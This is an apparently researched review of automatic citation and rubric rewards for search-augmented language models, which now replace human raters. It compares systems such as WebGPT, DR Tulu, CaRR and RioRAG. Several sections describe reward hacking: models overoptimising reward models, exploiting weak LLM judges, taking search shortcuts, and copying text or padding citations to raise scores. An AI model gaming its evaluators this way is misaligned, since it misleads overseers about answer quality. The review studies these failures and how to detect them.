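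For each question, RioRAG retrieves web pages, extracts short facts from each page and merges them into a checklist without duplicates. The reward is the share of the checklist that the answer covers, so an answer containing seven of ten facts scores 0.7. Above a set length, the score shrinks as the answer grows, which discourages the model from including everything it found.

The researchers call this reward verifiable because a person can trace each matched fact to its page. It needs no reference answer, and they removed the human-written answers from the 10,000 ELI5 questions they used for training. But the reward doesn't require citations or directly penalise an unsupported claim. An answer with seven listed facts and an invented one would still score 0.7, unless the extra claim made it too long.

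Wang and colleagues trained RioRAG with GRPO and compared it with several other methods, including their own versions of GopherCite. On the LongFact benchmark, RioRAG's answers contained 72.8% of the expected facts, compared with 63.2% for the best alternative, but this measure closely resembles the reward. RioRAG also scored highest for faithfulness to the retrieved text on a second benchmark, RAGChecker, with 58.2 against 53.1 for the next best method. The reward did not measure faithfulness directly, so this gain is harder to explain as the model only learning to raise its reward score.

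### What people still supply

People no longer compare these systems' answers to produce the reward, but each system still relies on human work. The table lists the main human contributions to the training signal and how the researchers judged the main results.

| System | Human input to training | Judge of the main results |
|---|---|---|
| WebGLM | Forum votes and hand-checked examples for the citation filter | Human evaluators |
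| Huang and colleagues | Lists of key facts and NLI training labels | The NLI model used for the reward, plus checks against the key facts |
| Sim and colleagues | Stored answers and NLI training labels | Automatic scores for answers, refusals and citations |
| DR Tulu | Questions from real users | LLM judges, with rubrics that people wrote or checked |
| EvidenceRL | Hospital diagnosis codes, exam answers and NLI training labels | The NLI model used for the reward, then a second one |
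| RioRAG | Questions from ELI5 users | Automatic scores for fact coverage and faithfulness |

WebGLM is the only one of the six whose main results came from human raters. The others used automatic scores to evaluate models trained to raise similar scores, so readers have to trust that the scores still agree with human judgment of those models' answers.

Much of this human work happened before these projects began, so it can't correct a mistake that appears only during training. Some human input is also indirect. Huang and colleagues' model learned the citation format from ChatGPT, which had been trained partly on human comparisons.

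Researchers can also use human judgment to choose a scorer. Leung and colleagues recommend testing an LLM judge against human-reviewed labels before using it as a reward. Their own test needed only 1,248 reviewed decisions, and that number doesn't grow as the judge scores more answers. But training changes the answers the judge scores, so it may not stay as accurate as it was in the test.

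## What happens when a model is optimised against an automatic score?

The score tends to rise more than the quality it is meant to measure. In mild cases, human raters find a smaller improvement than the score indicated. In worse cases, the model learns to write answers that the automatic judge wrongly accepts, and quality stalls or falls. Reward models trained on human comparisons have the same weakness, so this section starts with them.

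### Overoptimising a human-trained reward model

WebGPT's reward model only approximated what raters preferred, and Nakano and colleagues warned that training can easily overoptimise it, especially through reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n already has a version of this problem. Picking the top-scoring answer out of 64 favours answers that the reward model happens to overrate, just as the highest of 64 noisy measurements is usually too high. The winner's score therefore overstates how much people will like it. For a fairer estimate, Nakano and colleagues picked the answer with the original reward model, then scored it with the second, "validation" reward model, which they also used in place of raters in their experiments on data and model size. An answer that the original reward model overrated by accident probably wasn't overrated by the validation model too. The validation scores were reliable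 for n up to 64, but they expected these scores to become too high for much larger n, presumably because the two reward models learned from similar data and share some errors.

For reinforcement learning, they relied on the drift penalty, with β set to 0.02, and on stopping early. They compared a couple of limits on drift using human evaluations, then stopped training the largest model after 18 rounds. By then its KL divergence from the starting model was about 12 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per episode, so a typical episode of browsing and answering had become about $e^{12}$, or 160,000, times as probable as before training. Best-of-64 cannot make any answer more than 64 times as probable, which helps explain why reinforcement learning has more room to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

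It is less clear how much overoptimisation harmed WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues suggested it as one possible reason why reinforcement learning added little to best-of-64. GopherCite gives a more direct sign, since raters found a smaller share of its ELI5 answers plausible when the reward model chose from more candidates. Two of WebGPT's developers, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, later studied the effect with Leo Gao. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), they found that optimising against a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowers the score from a separate "gold" reward model.

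### Choosing passages by AutoAIS

Bohnet and colleagues ran an early test in which a system used an automatic attribution score, AutoAIS, to pick which Wikipedia paragraph to cite. They used the score only for this choice, not to train a model, and then had people rate the results.

They tried this with two systems. The first fetched 50 paragraphs, used a language model with 3 billion parameters to write an answer from the top-ranked one, and cited that paragraph. In the second, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM answered from memory. The system then searched with the question and answer together, fetched 50 paragraphs, and cited the highest-ranked one that contained the answer. The new versions instead cited whichever of the 50 paragraphs had the highest AutoAIS score.

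The table gives the share of 1,000 answers that raters judged attributable, with standard errors, and the share that matched a stored correct answer.

| System | Attributable, original choice | Attributable, AutoAIS choice | Matched stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then answer | 65.5% ± 1.5 | 71.4% ± 1.4 | 41.1%, then 53.3% |
| Answer from memory, then search | 55.6% ± 1.5 | 59.0% ± 1.5 | 49.5% both times |

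Human ratings rose for both systems, so AutoAIS was a useful guide. The second system is the cleaner test because only its cited paragraphs changed. Its gain was smaller, at 3.4 points, and not very large next to the standard errors. The first system gained 5.9 points, but its answers changed too, so better paragraphs may not account for the whole gain.

The gains were smaller than the AutoAIS scores suggested. Across the other systems, human ratings rose almost in a straight line with AutoAIS scores (a correlation of 0.96), but both reranked systems fell below that line. Bohnet and colleagues attribute this to noise in AutoAIS's scores for single answers, so the paragraph with the highest score is not always the one people would choose.

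This noise matters much more when a system chooses from 50 paragraphs. Suppose a scorer wrongly accepts only 2% of unsupporting paragraphs. If an answer is checked against 50 such paragraphs and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass ($1 - 0.98^{50}$), and the system will then cite it. A scorer can therefore be accurate enough to compare systems that don't use it and still be misleading about a system that uses it to choose citations.

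For this reason, Bohnet and colleagues reported only human ratings for the reranked systems, not AutoAIS scores, and encouraged other researchers to keep the two uses separate. However, they also suggested AutoAIS as a noisy training signal, and in 2024 Huang and colleagues used the same kind of NLI model for both the training reward and the main evaluation.

### How a judge's errors enter training

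Suppose a judge accepts 90% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones. If 60 of a model's 100 claims are supported, the judge accepts 54 of them and 8 of the other 40. Of the 62 claims it accepts, 87% are sound. If only 30 claims are supported, it accepts 27 of those and 14 of the other 70, and just 66% of the accepted claims are sound. In general, if a share $s$ of the claims is supported, the sound share of the accepted claims is

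$$\frac{0.9s}{0.9s + 0.2(1-s)}$$

As the figures for GPT-5.4-mini also showed, the same judge gives a cleaner reward to a model that already cites well.

This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random, so a claim's wording doesn't predict whether the judge will get it wrong. Random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction. If acceptance earns 1 point, a supported claim earns 0.9 on average and an unsupported one 0.2, so the model still gains 0.7 by supporting a claim, compared with 1 under a perfect judge. The errors only partly cancel, because training uses a limited number of claims.

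Errors in one direction don't cancel out. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of unsupported claims that repeat the source's key terms. Such a claim scores 0.8 on average, four times as much as other unsupported claims and only 0.1 less than a supported one. It may also be much easier to write, since the model doesn't have to find evidence.

If the model learns to write all 40 of its unsupported claims this way, the judge accepts 32 of them instead of 8. The total accepted rises from 62 to 86, although the number of supported claims is still 60. A developer who watches only the score sees a gain of 24 points, but the share of accepted claims that are supported has fallen from 87% to 63%.

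### Writing for the judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this pattern in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to answer medical and science questions. An LLM judge scored each answer against a rubric written for the question. The answers did not need citations, but the judge's task was similar to checking support, because both involve comparing a text with a written statement.

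They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A separate panel of three frontier models graded the same answers on the same rubrics but never influenced training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92% of both.

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel models rejected.

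| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of what the model had newly learned was wrong according to the panel. The reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

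Mahmoud and colleagues grouped 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had left unstated or incomplete. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the precise point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions. Citation judges make similar errors, such as crediting a passage that only shares a sentence's theme. A citation reward is therefore probably open to the same exploits, though this experiment did not test one.

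In ordinary training, several biases of a judge can act at once, which makes it hard to tell which one the model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges known biases. This let them reproduce the exploitation reliably and identify when it began.

Problems remained even with a more accurate judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the answers of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

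Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics' design, though their evidence is correlational. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to things it should avoid. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones. The panel also consists of LLMs, which may make the same mistakes as the judges. But the result shows that a model can exploit what a score leaves out as well as what the judge gets wrong.

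### Copying, extra citations and safer claims

There is less evidence for exploits specific to citations. Copying is the most obvious one, because a source nearly always supports a sentence taken from it. ALCE showed that submitting the top search result as the answer scores 99.4% for citation recall and precision, though it did not train a model to do this. Shao and colleagues give verbatim copying to raise citation precision as an example of the reward hacking that DR Tulu's training has to suppress, but they report no measurement of it.

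A model can add citations to exploit any reward that pools the cited sources, since each extra page is another chance that something will support the claim. CaRR, a citation reward for search agents, counts at most 20 cited web pages as a precaution against this. A reward model trained on casual human votes could have the same problem, because Search Arena's voters favoured answers with more citations even when the citations were irrelevant.

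Leung and colleagues argue that a judge that rejects many good citations could lead a model to hedge or cite too little, and that a lenient judge could lead it to exploit the leniency. Both are predictions, since they tested judges but did not train a model.

The first could happen under DR Tulu's reward formula, which automatically gives a score of 1 to any sentence that needs no citation. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of supporting citations in Leung and colleagues' test, so with a judge like that, a properly cited claim would score only about 0.53 on average. A model could then raise its citation reward by replacing specific findings with statements too obvious to need a source. DR Tulu's rubrics create the opposite incentive because they reward specific content.

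### CaRR

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv et al., 2026) introduces CaRR (Citation-aware Rubric Rewards) to stop search agents from taking shortcuts. Many agents get a reward only for a correct final answer, so an agent that guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that checks every part of the question.

CaRR works on artificial questions that take several steps to solve. Suppose the question is where the musician was born whose first solo album was the soundtrack to a 1968 film by Joe Massot. Before training, an LLM breaks the question into statements with blanks:

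1. Joe Massot directed [film], released in 1968.
2. [Album] is the soundtrack to [film].
3. [Album] was the first solo album by [musician].
4. [Musician] was born in [city].

The reward for a response then depends on three checks. First, a judge LLM looks for the names that fill the blanks, and a statement passes only if the response gives all of its names. Next, a program collects what the agent read from the pages it cites, and the judge decides whether this text fully supports each completed statement. Finally, the program starts from the answer and follows shared names from one supported statement to the next. In this example, it would go from Liverpool to George Harrison, then to *Wonderwall Music* and the film *Wonderwall*. The reward is the fraction of all the statements that the program reaches this way.

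If a response supports statements 1 and 4 but never names the album, the program can't connect Harrison to the film. Statement 1 then doesn't count, so the score is 1/4 instead of 2/4.

CaRR adds this rubric score to the reward for a correct answer, but only when the answer is correct:

$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{answer}}\,\hat{R}_{\text{rubric}}$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $\hat{R}_{\text{rubric}}$ is the response's rubric score divided by the highest rubric score among responses to the same question. A correct answer with half the highest rubric score gets a reward of 0.85, and a wrong answer gets 0 however well the agent cites its sources.

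Zhang and colleagues removed parts of this design one at a time and trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on each version. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over four search benchmarks, when the agent could use 128,000 tokens per question.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 28.7% |
| Full CaRR | 36.6% |
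| CaRR without the check for names | 34.3% |
| CaRR without the check for connections | 31.9% |
| CaRR with rubric scores for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

Zhang and colleagues report that agents exploited the version of CaRR without the check for connections. The agents learned to find names that satisfied isolated statements but had nothing to do with the final answer. Their accuracy was 4.7 points lower than with full CaRR.

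Giving rubric scores to wrong answers did even more damage. GRPO compares responses within a group, so when few or none are correct, a well-cited wrong answer can score above the group's average and become more probable. Average accuracy also varied with the weight of the rubric score. It was 30.8% with a weight of 0.1 and 32.4% with 0.5, both below the result for 0.3.

Rewarding only correct answers also led the agent to take a shortcut. During training, it made fewer and fewer searches, and in the cases the researchers read, it tended to settle on an answer from the last few steps of the question without checking the rest. The shortcut worked within the 64,000 tokens allowed during training, where the reward raised average accuracy from 22.8% to 27.8%. With 128,000 tokens, the agent did worse than before reinforcement learning.

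Zhang and colleagues also found that training changed how much evidence supported a 30-billion-parameter agent's answers, even on questions that every version had answered correctly. Out of 10.1 statements per question, the cited pages supported 6.2 before reinforcement learning, 5.3 after training on correct answers alone and 6.6 after training with CaRR.

Benchmark accuracy is a good test here because a different LLM from the training judge compares the answers with stored correct ones. But it doesn't measure the quality of individual citations. CaRR pools the text from all the cited pages, so it can reward a response that cites the right page beside the wrong claim. The method also needs questions whose hidden steps an LLM can list in advance, and an ordinary request for an explanation may not have such steps.

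### Changing what the model optimises

CaRR counts the rubric score only if the answer is correct. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar remedy for rubrics that add up their criteria: group the criteria so that a citation scores only if it meets all of them. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to whether a citation exists, whether its link works, whether the page is on topic and whether it supports the claim. A citation that meets the three easy criteria but fails the last scores 0.75 when the criteria are added up and 0 when they are grouped.

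DR Tulu's training instead changes the rubrics as the model changes. Shao and colleagues tested this on a single request to write a survey of a research field, with one fixed criterion about naming the field's first paper. Some responses unexpectedly contained Python code, which the criterion did not penalise. In another run, an LLM compared the responses and could add criteria. It added penalties for irrelevant code, and responses containing such code became less common than in the run with the fixed criterion. In DR Tulu's full training, removing the evolving criteria lowered average benchmark scores by up to 2 points, and the gap widened over time.

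The information used to write a rubric also affects the scores. Shao and colleagues trained an early version of DR Tulu for 500 steps with each of three kinds of fixed rubric. A single general rubric raised the score on ScholarQA-CS2 from 73.4 to 80.6 but lowered the scores on the other three benchmarks, so the average rose only from 54.7 to 54.8. The average reached 55.6 with rubrics that an LLM wrote for each question without search results, and 56.7 with rubrics based on search results.

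*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some rubric criteria at each training step, so the model never optimises exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. It also lists an older remedy for learned reward models, combining several of them so that the model being trained gains less from exploiting the errors of any one.

### Checking with another judge or with people

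All of these methods still need a measurement that the training did not optimise. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to questions unlike those used in training. A growing gap between their scores or a growing share of criteria that only the training judge accepts is a warning.

Using a second judge can considerably change the size of a result, as it did when a different NLI model measured EvidenceRL's gains. Shao and colleagues found that the DR Tulu models with the highest training reward did not always score best on outside benchmarks, although reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within a single run. They suspect that some models had adapted to what the training judge scores highly, but differences between the training questions and the benchmarks could also explain the mismatch.

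Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the trained model. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to answer as if it had the rubric. In all four main training runs, the measure followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's reward could not be used to decide when to stop, because it kept rising until the end of training or very near it.

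Human checks are most informative on answers written after optimisation. Bohnet and colleagues found the shortfall in AutoAIS because their raters judged the reranked answers. Zhang and colleagues compared CaRR's judge with human assessments of 164 statements and found it 95.1% accurate, but the responses came from an agent that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so training had not yet rewarded it for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

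## What did human raters judge that automatic scores leave out?

The biggest omission is source reliability, since citation rewards rarely depend on who published the cited page. Rubrics and LLM judges now cover, with uneven success, most of the other criteria that WebGPT's and GopherCite's raters applied. Neither the raters nor the automatic support checks tested whether the model used the source it cited.

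| Criterion | Human raters | Automatic counterpart in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source reliability | WebGPT's raters rated each reference's trustworthiness | Scores for the type or quality of a page, mostly in evaluations |
| Core question answered | Part of WebGPT's final preference and GopherCite's "plausible" label | Stored answers and rubrics |
| Useful detail | Part of the final preference | Rubrics and checklists of facts |
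| Coherence | Part of the final preference, together with citation errors | Fluency scores, and programs that check links and identifiers |
| Common knowledge | WebGPT's raters accepted it without a source | An LLM decides whether a claim needs a citation |
| Abstention | Not compared directly; GopherCite declined when its reward model's score was low | Rewards for refusing, and audits that count refusals |

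### Source reliability

A support judge often can't tell a good source from a bad one. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* receives the question, the statement and a snippet of the source, so its input doesn't identify the publisher unless the snippet does. The citation rewards of DR Tulu and CaRR have no term for source quality. If a personal blog and a health agency state the same medical claim, citing either can therefore earn the same reward.

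Seo and colleagues measured how often this matters. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten commercial models and collected 761,495 citations that they could check. An LLM classified each question by field and each cited page by type, such as official institution, research paper or blog. A fixed table then gave each combination of field and page type a suitability score from 1 to 5. Panels of ten specialists per field had checked the table, so the LLM did not have to decide how far to trust each page.

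By this measure, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable types of source, and 30.6% misrepresented their source. An unsuitable source type was the only fault in 19.8% of all citations, and a support check would probably have passed most of these.

The models that chose more suitable sources often represented them less accurately. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42.3% misrepresented the page. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A reward based only on whether sources support the claims would therefore favour Claude Haiku's citations, although GPT-5's sources suited the questions better.

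Differences between the five providers explained 88–96% of the variation in citation quality. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the providers' search systems. If they are right, training a model to write better citations would leave much of the problem unsolved. But providers also train their models differently, and the comparison cannot fully separate the effects of search and training.

Scoring sources by type is crude because it fails a careful doctor's blog on a medical question and passes a government page that contains an error. The researchers could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited web addresses, and forums were especially likely to block retrieval, so the true share of unsuitable sources is probably higher than 27.1%.

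Other audits looked for particular kinds of bad sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the distinct sources these systems cited, a detection tool flagged about 16% as AI-generated. AI-generated pages may repeat errors that a language model invented, though they aren't necessarily wrong.

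NewsGuard checked 168 election answers from seven chatbots for citations of partisan websites that resemble local newspapers. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells reliability ratings for news sources, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. A study by the States United Democracy Center (2026) found that AI tools directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

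Shopping answers carry a more immediate risk. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the company Podqi found risky shops in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Only 9% of the answers that showed a risky shop included a warning to avoid it.

These figures don't show that AI tools choose worse sources than ordinary search does. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) made that comparison with NewsGuard's help. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them, and chatbots passed on false narratives less often than the first page of search results did.

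#### Scoring the page itself

In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to score individual pages instead of types. Their LLM evaluator scores each page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. Three concern the page's content (relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality). The other five are freshness, layout, and the accountability or reputation of the author, the owner and the website.

Two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand. The evaluator's marks differed from theirs by an average of 0.37 points for factual accuracy, 0.41 for the website's authority and 0.91 for freshness. The researchers also used these 45 pages to choose the examples in the evaluator's instructions, so its errors on new pages may be larger.

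They then scored 3,996 sources from 12 systems. GPT-5 came first overall and on six of the eight marks, which fits Seo and colleagues' finding that it chose suitable types of source. A search tool from Gensee, a company with which one of the researchers is affiliated, came third, mainly because of its relevance, and did less well on authority. An unreliable source can still get a good average across all eight marks if its page is relevant and readable.

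A system can also use source quality before it writes anything. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a reliability weight for its type. Suppose a blog has a similarity of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5, while a health agency's page has a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 0.9. The agency's page ranks first, with 0.54 against the blog's 0.40. The method retrieved fewer misleading documents in a test on 120 health documents, a very small collection compared with the web.

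*DRNOISE* (2026) kept the task, the true records and the search tool the same, then added a single plausible document that directly stated a conflicting answer. The accuracy of one research agent running on GPT-5.4 fell by 48 percentage points. An answer that cited the misleading document would pass a support check, because the document states that answer.

An answer can cite only reliable pages and still be one-sided. WebGPT's developers worried about this kind of cherry-picking, which their raters could easily miss because the raters saw only the evidence the model had selected. *DeepTRACE* scores one-sidedness automatically and found that search engines and deep research agents often gave one-sided, highly confident answers to debatable questions.

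According to the August 2026 survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, no benchmark yet checks the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to source reliability. Seo and colleagues' audit comes close, but it judges reliability only by page type.

### Answering the question in useful detail

A support score doesn't measure whether an answer addresses the question. When a question has a short correct answer, a program or an LLM can compare the reply with the stored answer. In CaRR, Zhang and colleagues give the citation reward only to replies that match the stored answer.

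Long answers need a rubric. Shao and colleagues have a judge mark each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or unmet (0), and calculate

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k j_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $j_k$ is the mark and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Harmful content has a negative weight. Suppose a question asks whether two medicines are safe together. Naming the interaction is worth 5, listing the warning signs is worth 3, and recommending a dangerous dose costs 4. An answer that names the interaction and lists some of the signs scores 6.5/8, or 0.81. If it also recommends the dangerous dose, it scores 2.5/8, or 0.31.

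Unlike a human preference, this score shows why one answer beat another. It also seems to work as a training signal. Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu from 38.1 to 52.8 on HealthBench and from 68.5 to 75.7 on ResearchQA, using rubrics that people had written or checked for those benchmarks. But rubrics tend to reward adding material. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, answers became more complete but less accurate and much less concise. WebGPT's raters, by contrast, could mark an answer down for irrelevant information.

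Commercial systems still lose many points on such rubrics. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites results from DRACO, a set of 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, the two weakest areas.

### Coherence, common knowledge and abstention

Citation rewards now mostly omit coherence. ALCE reports a fluency score, but Huang and colleagues left fluency out when they turned ALCE's citation measures into a reward. Recent models write fluently before this training begins, and the penalty for drift helps keep them fluent. Programs have fully replaced raters for one part of this criterion, since they can check whether a link opens or a cited identifier exists.

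Common knowledge is harder to judge. DR Tulu's judge decides whether an uncited claim needs a source, and that decision can greatly change the reward. There is little evidence on how well judges make this decision. Leung and colleagues and Seo and colleagues tested their judges only on claims that already had a citation. Human judgments aren't a firm standard either, because people disagree about what counts as common knowledge.

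Sim and colleagues included a reward for refusing, but one of their models still attempted every question. Commercial chatbots have also become less likely to refuse. In NewsGuard's tests of chatbots with false claims from the news, refusals fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% in August 2025, while the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35% (results reposted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, 2025).

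NewsGuard calls the decline in refusals a key factor, but it can't be the only one. If both figures are shares of all prompts, chatbots repeated the false claim in about 26% of the replies they attempted in 2024 (18 out of 69), compared with 35% a year later.

A high refusal rate isn't always a sign of good judgment. Khan and Bhuyan gave four related models the same passages and told them to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. On one set of questions, the search agent Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the time, compared with 37% for the model it was trained from. The researchers suspect Search-R1 would normally have searched again but had no way to do so in their test.

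### Did the model use the source it cites?

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document influenced the answer. GopherCite's raters could not determine this from a claim and a quotation, and neither can an NLI model. In 2024, Wallat and colleagues devised an early test, using Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters. They added a few words of the answer to a passage that the sentence did not cite, then checked whether the citation moved there. The original source is still available, so a model that cites the passage it relied on should keep citing it. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in 2026 with models of 7 billion parameters.

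Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original test lacked. They subtract the rate at which the model cites the passage without planted words. This makes a large difference in one variant, which plants words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence and counts a citation anywhere in the answer. Their base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cited the altered passage 79–90% of the time, depending on the question set, but it cited the same passage 100% of the time without the planted words, so the high rate by itself is not evidence of unfaithfulness.

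The main variant doesn't have this problem, because the model never cites the passage for that sentence without the planted words. The table shows how often each model switched its citation. The three search agents started from the base model, and their training rewarded correct answers rather than citations.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
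| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On the first three sets, which use Wikipedia, the base model switched for about one sentence in eight. Training for correct answers brought no detectable improvement. The only statistically significant change was that R-Search got worse on RAGTruth. However, the test could easily miss changes of a few points, and the agents had to use fixed passages instead of searching for their own.

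A model that switches its citation to the altered passage may also just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage now contains some of the claim's words. Khan and Bhuyan had not checked by hand how often this explanation applies.

They propose adding the test to training, with a penalty whenever the citation follows the planted words. This needs no judge, but a model might learn only to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, where the researchers always put them. *SOAR* (2026) instead has its agent declare whether each step of its reasoning comes from retrieved evidence or from its own knowledge, and bases the reward on whether the step matches the declared source. A match makes the reasoning easier to check, but the model could still have reached its conclusion some other way. SelfCite's reward is closer to a causal test because it comes from removing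 the cited text.

Unfaithful citations can still be useful to a reader. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) compared systems that cite while writing with systems that add or check citations after drafting. A source found only after the draft can't have shaped it, so such a citation is unfaithful by design. Yet two library experts found every claim properly supported in 78% of the outputs with later citations, compared with 69% of those cited during writing. Support may be enough for a reader who only wants to check a claim, but faithfulness matters more to one who wants to know why the model gave its answer, or whether it would change its answer if the source changed.

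### Where people still judge

People now do less routine scoring and spend more time setting and checking standards. Shao and colleagues, for example, worked with medical experts on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. The experts' facts determine whether an answer is right, and separate scores measure whether it gives the requested type of evidence and whether it explains how its sources relate.

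People also label examples to test automatic judges. Seo and colleagues used three annotators, and Leung and colleagues used one reviewer. The public still votes on sites such as Search Arena, but DR Tulu's developers used users' questions from it for training, not their votes.

Some of the largest final evaluations still depend on professionals. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, reports that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, experts judged 12,542 chatbot answers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the election answers failed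 on accuracy, bias or sourcing, but only about 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers therefore failed only on bias or sourcing, and those judgments depend heavily on the experts' standards.

There is good evidence that better judges could take over much of this work. Seo and colleagues' inexpensive judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. DR Tulu improved almost as much when a small open model replaced both GPT-4.1-mini, used as the judge, and GPT-4.1, used to write the training rubrics. Leung and colleagues also found that cheap judges could compete with expensive ones.

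The evidence is weaker for difficult cases. Leung and colleagues' six labelling LLMs disagreed on 378 decisions. Among these, individual LLMs matched the human reviewer's verdict on 38–85% of relevance decisions and 43–67% of support decisions. The selection favoured hard cases, and the single reviewer could be wrong, but a second opinion is most useful in such cases. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a research agent that scores its sources and records disagreements between them, but still calls for people to check the agent's output before anyone uses it in medicine, law or finance.

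With a more accurate judge, people would still have to decide what should count as a good source. *SourceBench* lowers a page's score for intrusive advertising, while Seo and colleagues' table uses only the field and the type of publication. Nakano and colleagues faced the same problem when they told raters how to judge trustworthiness. They did not expect everyone to agree with their choices and called for interdisciplinary research to develop better criteria.
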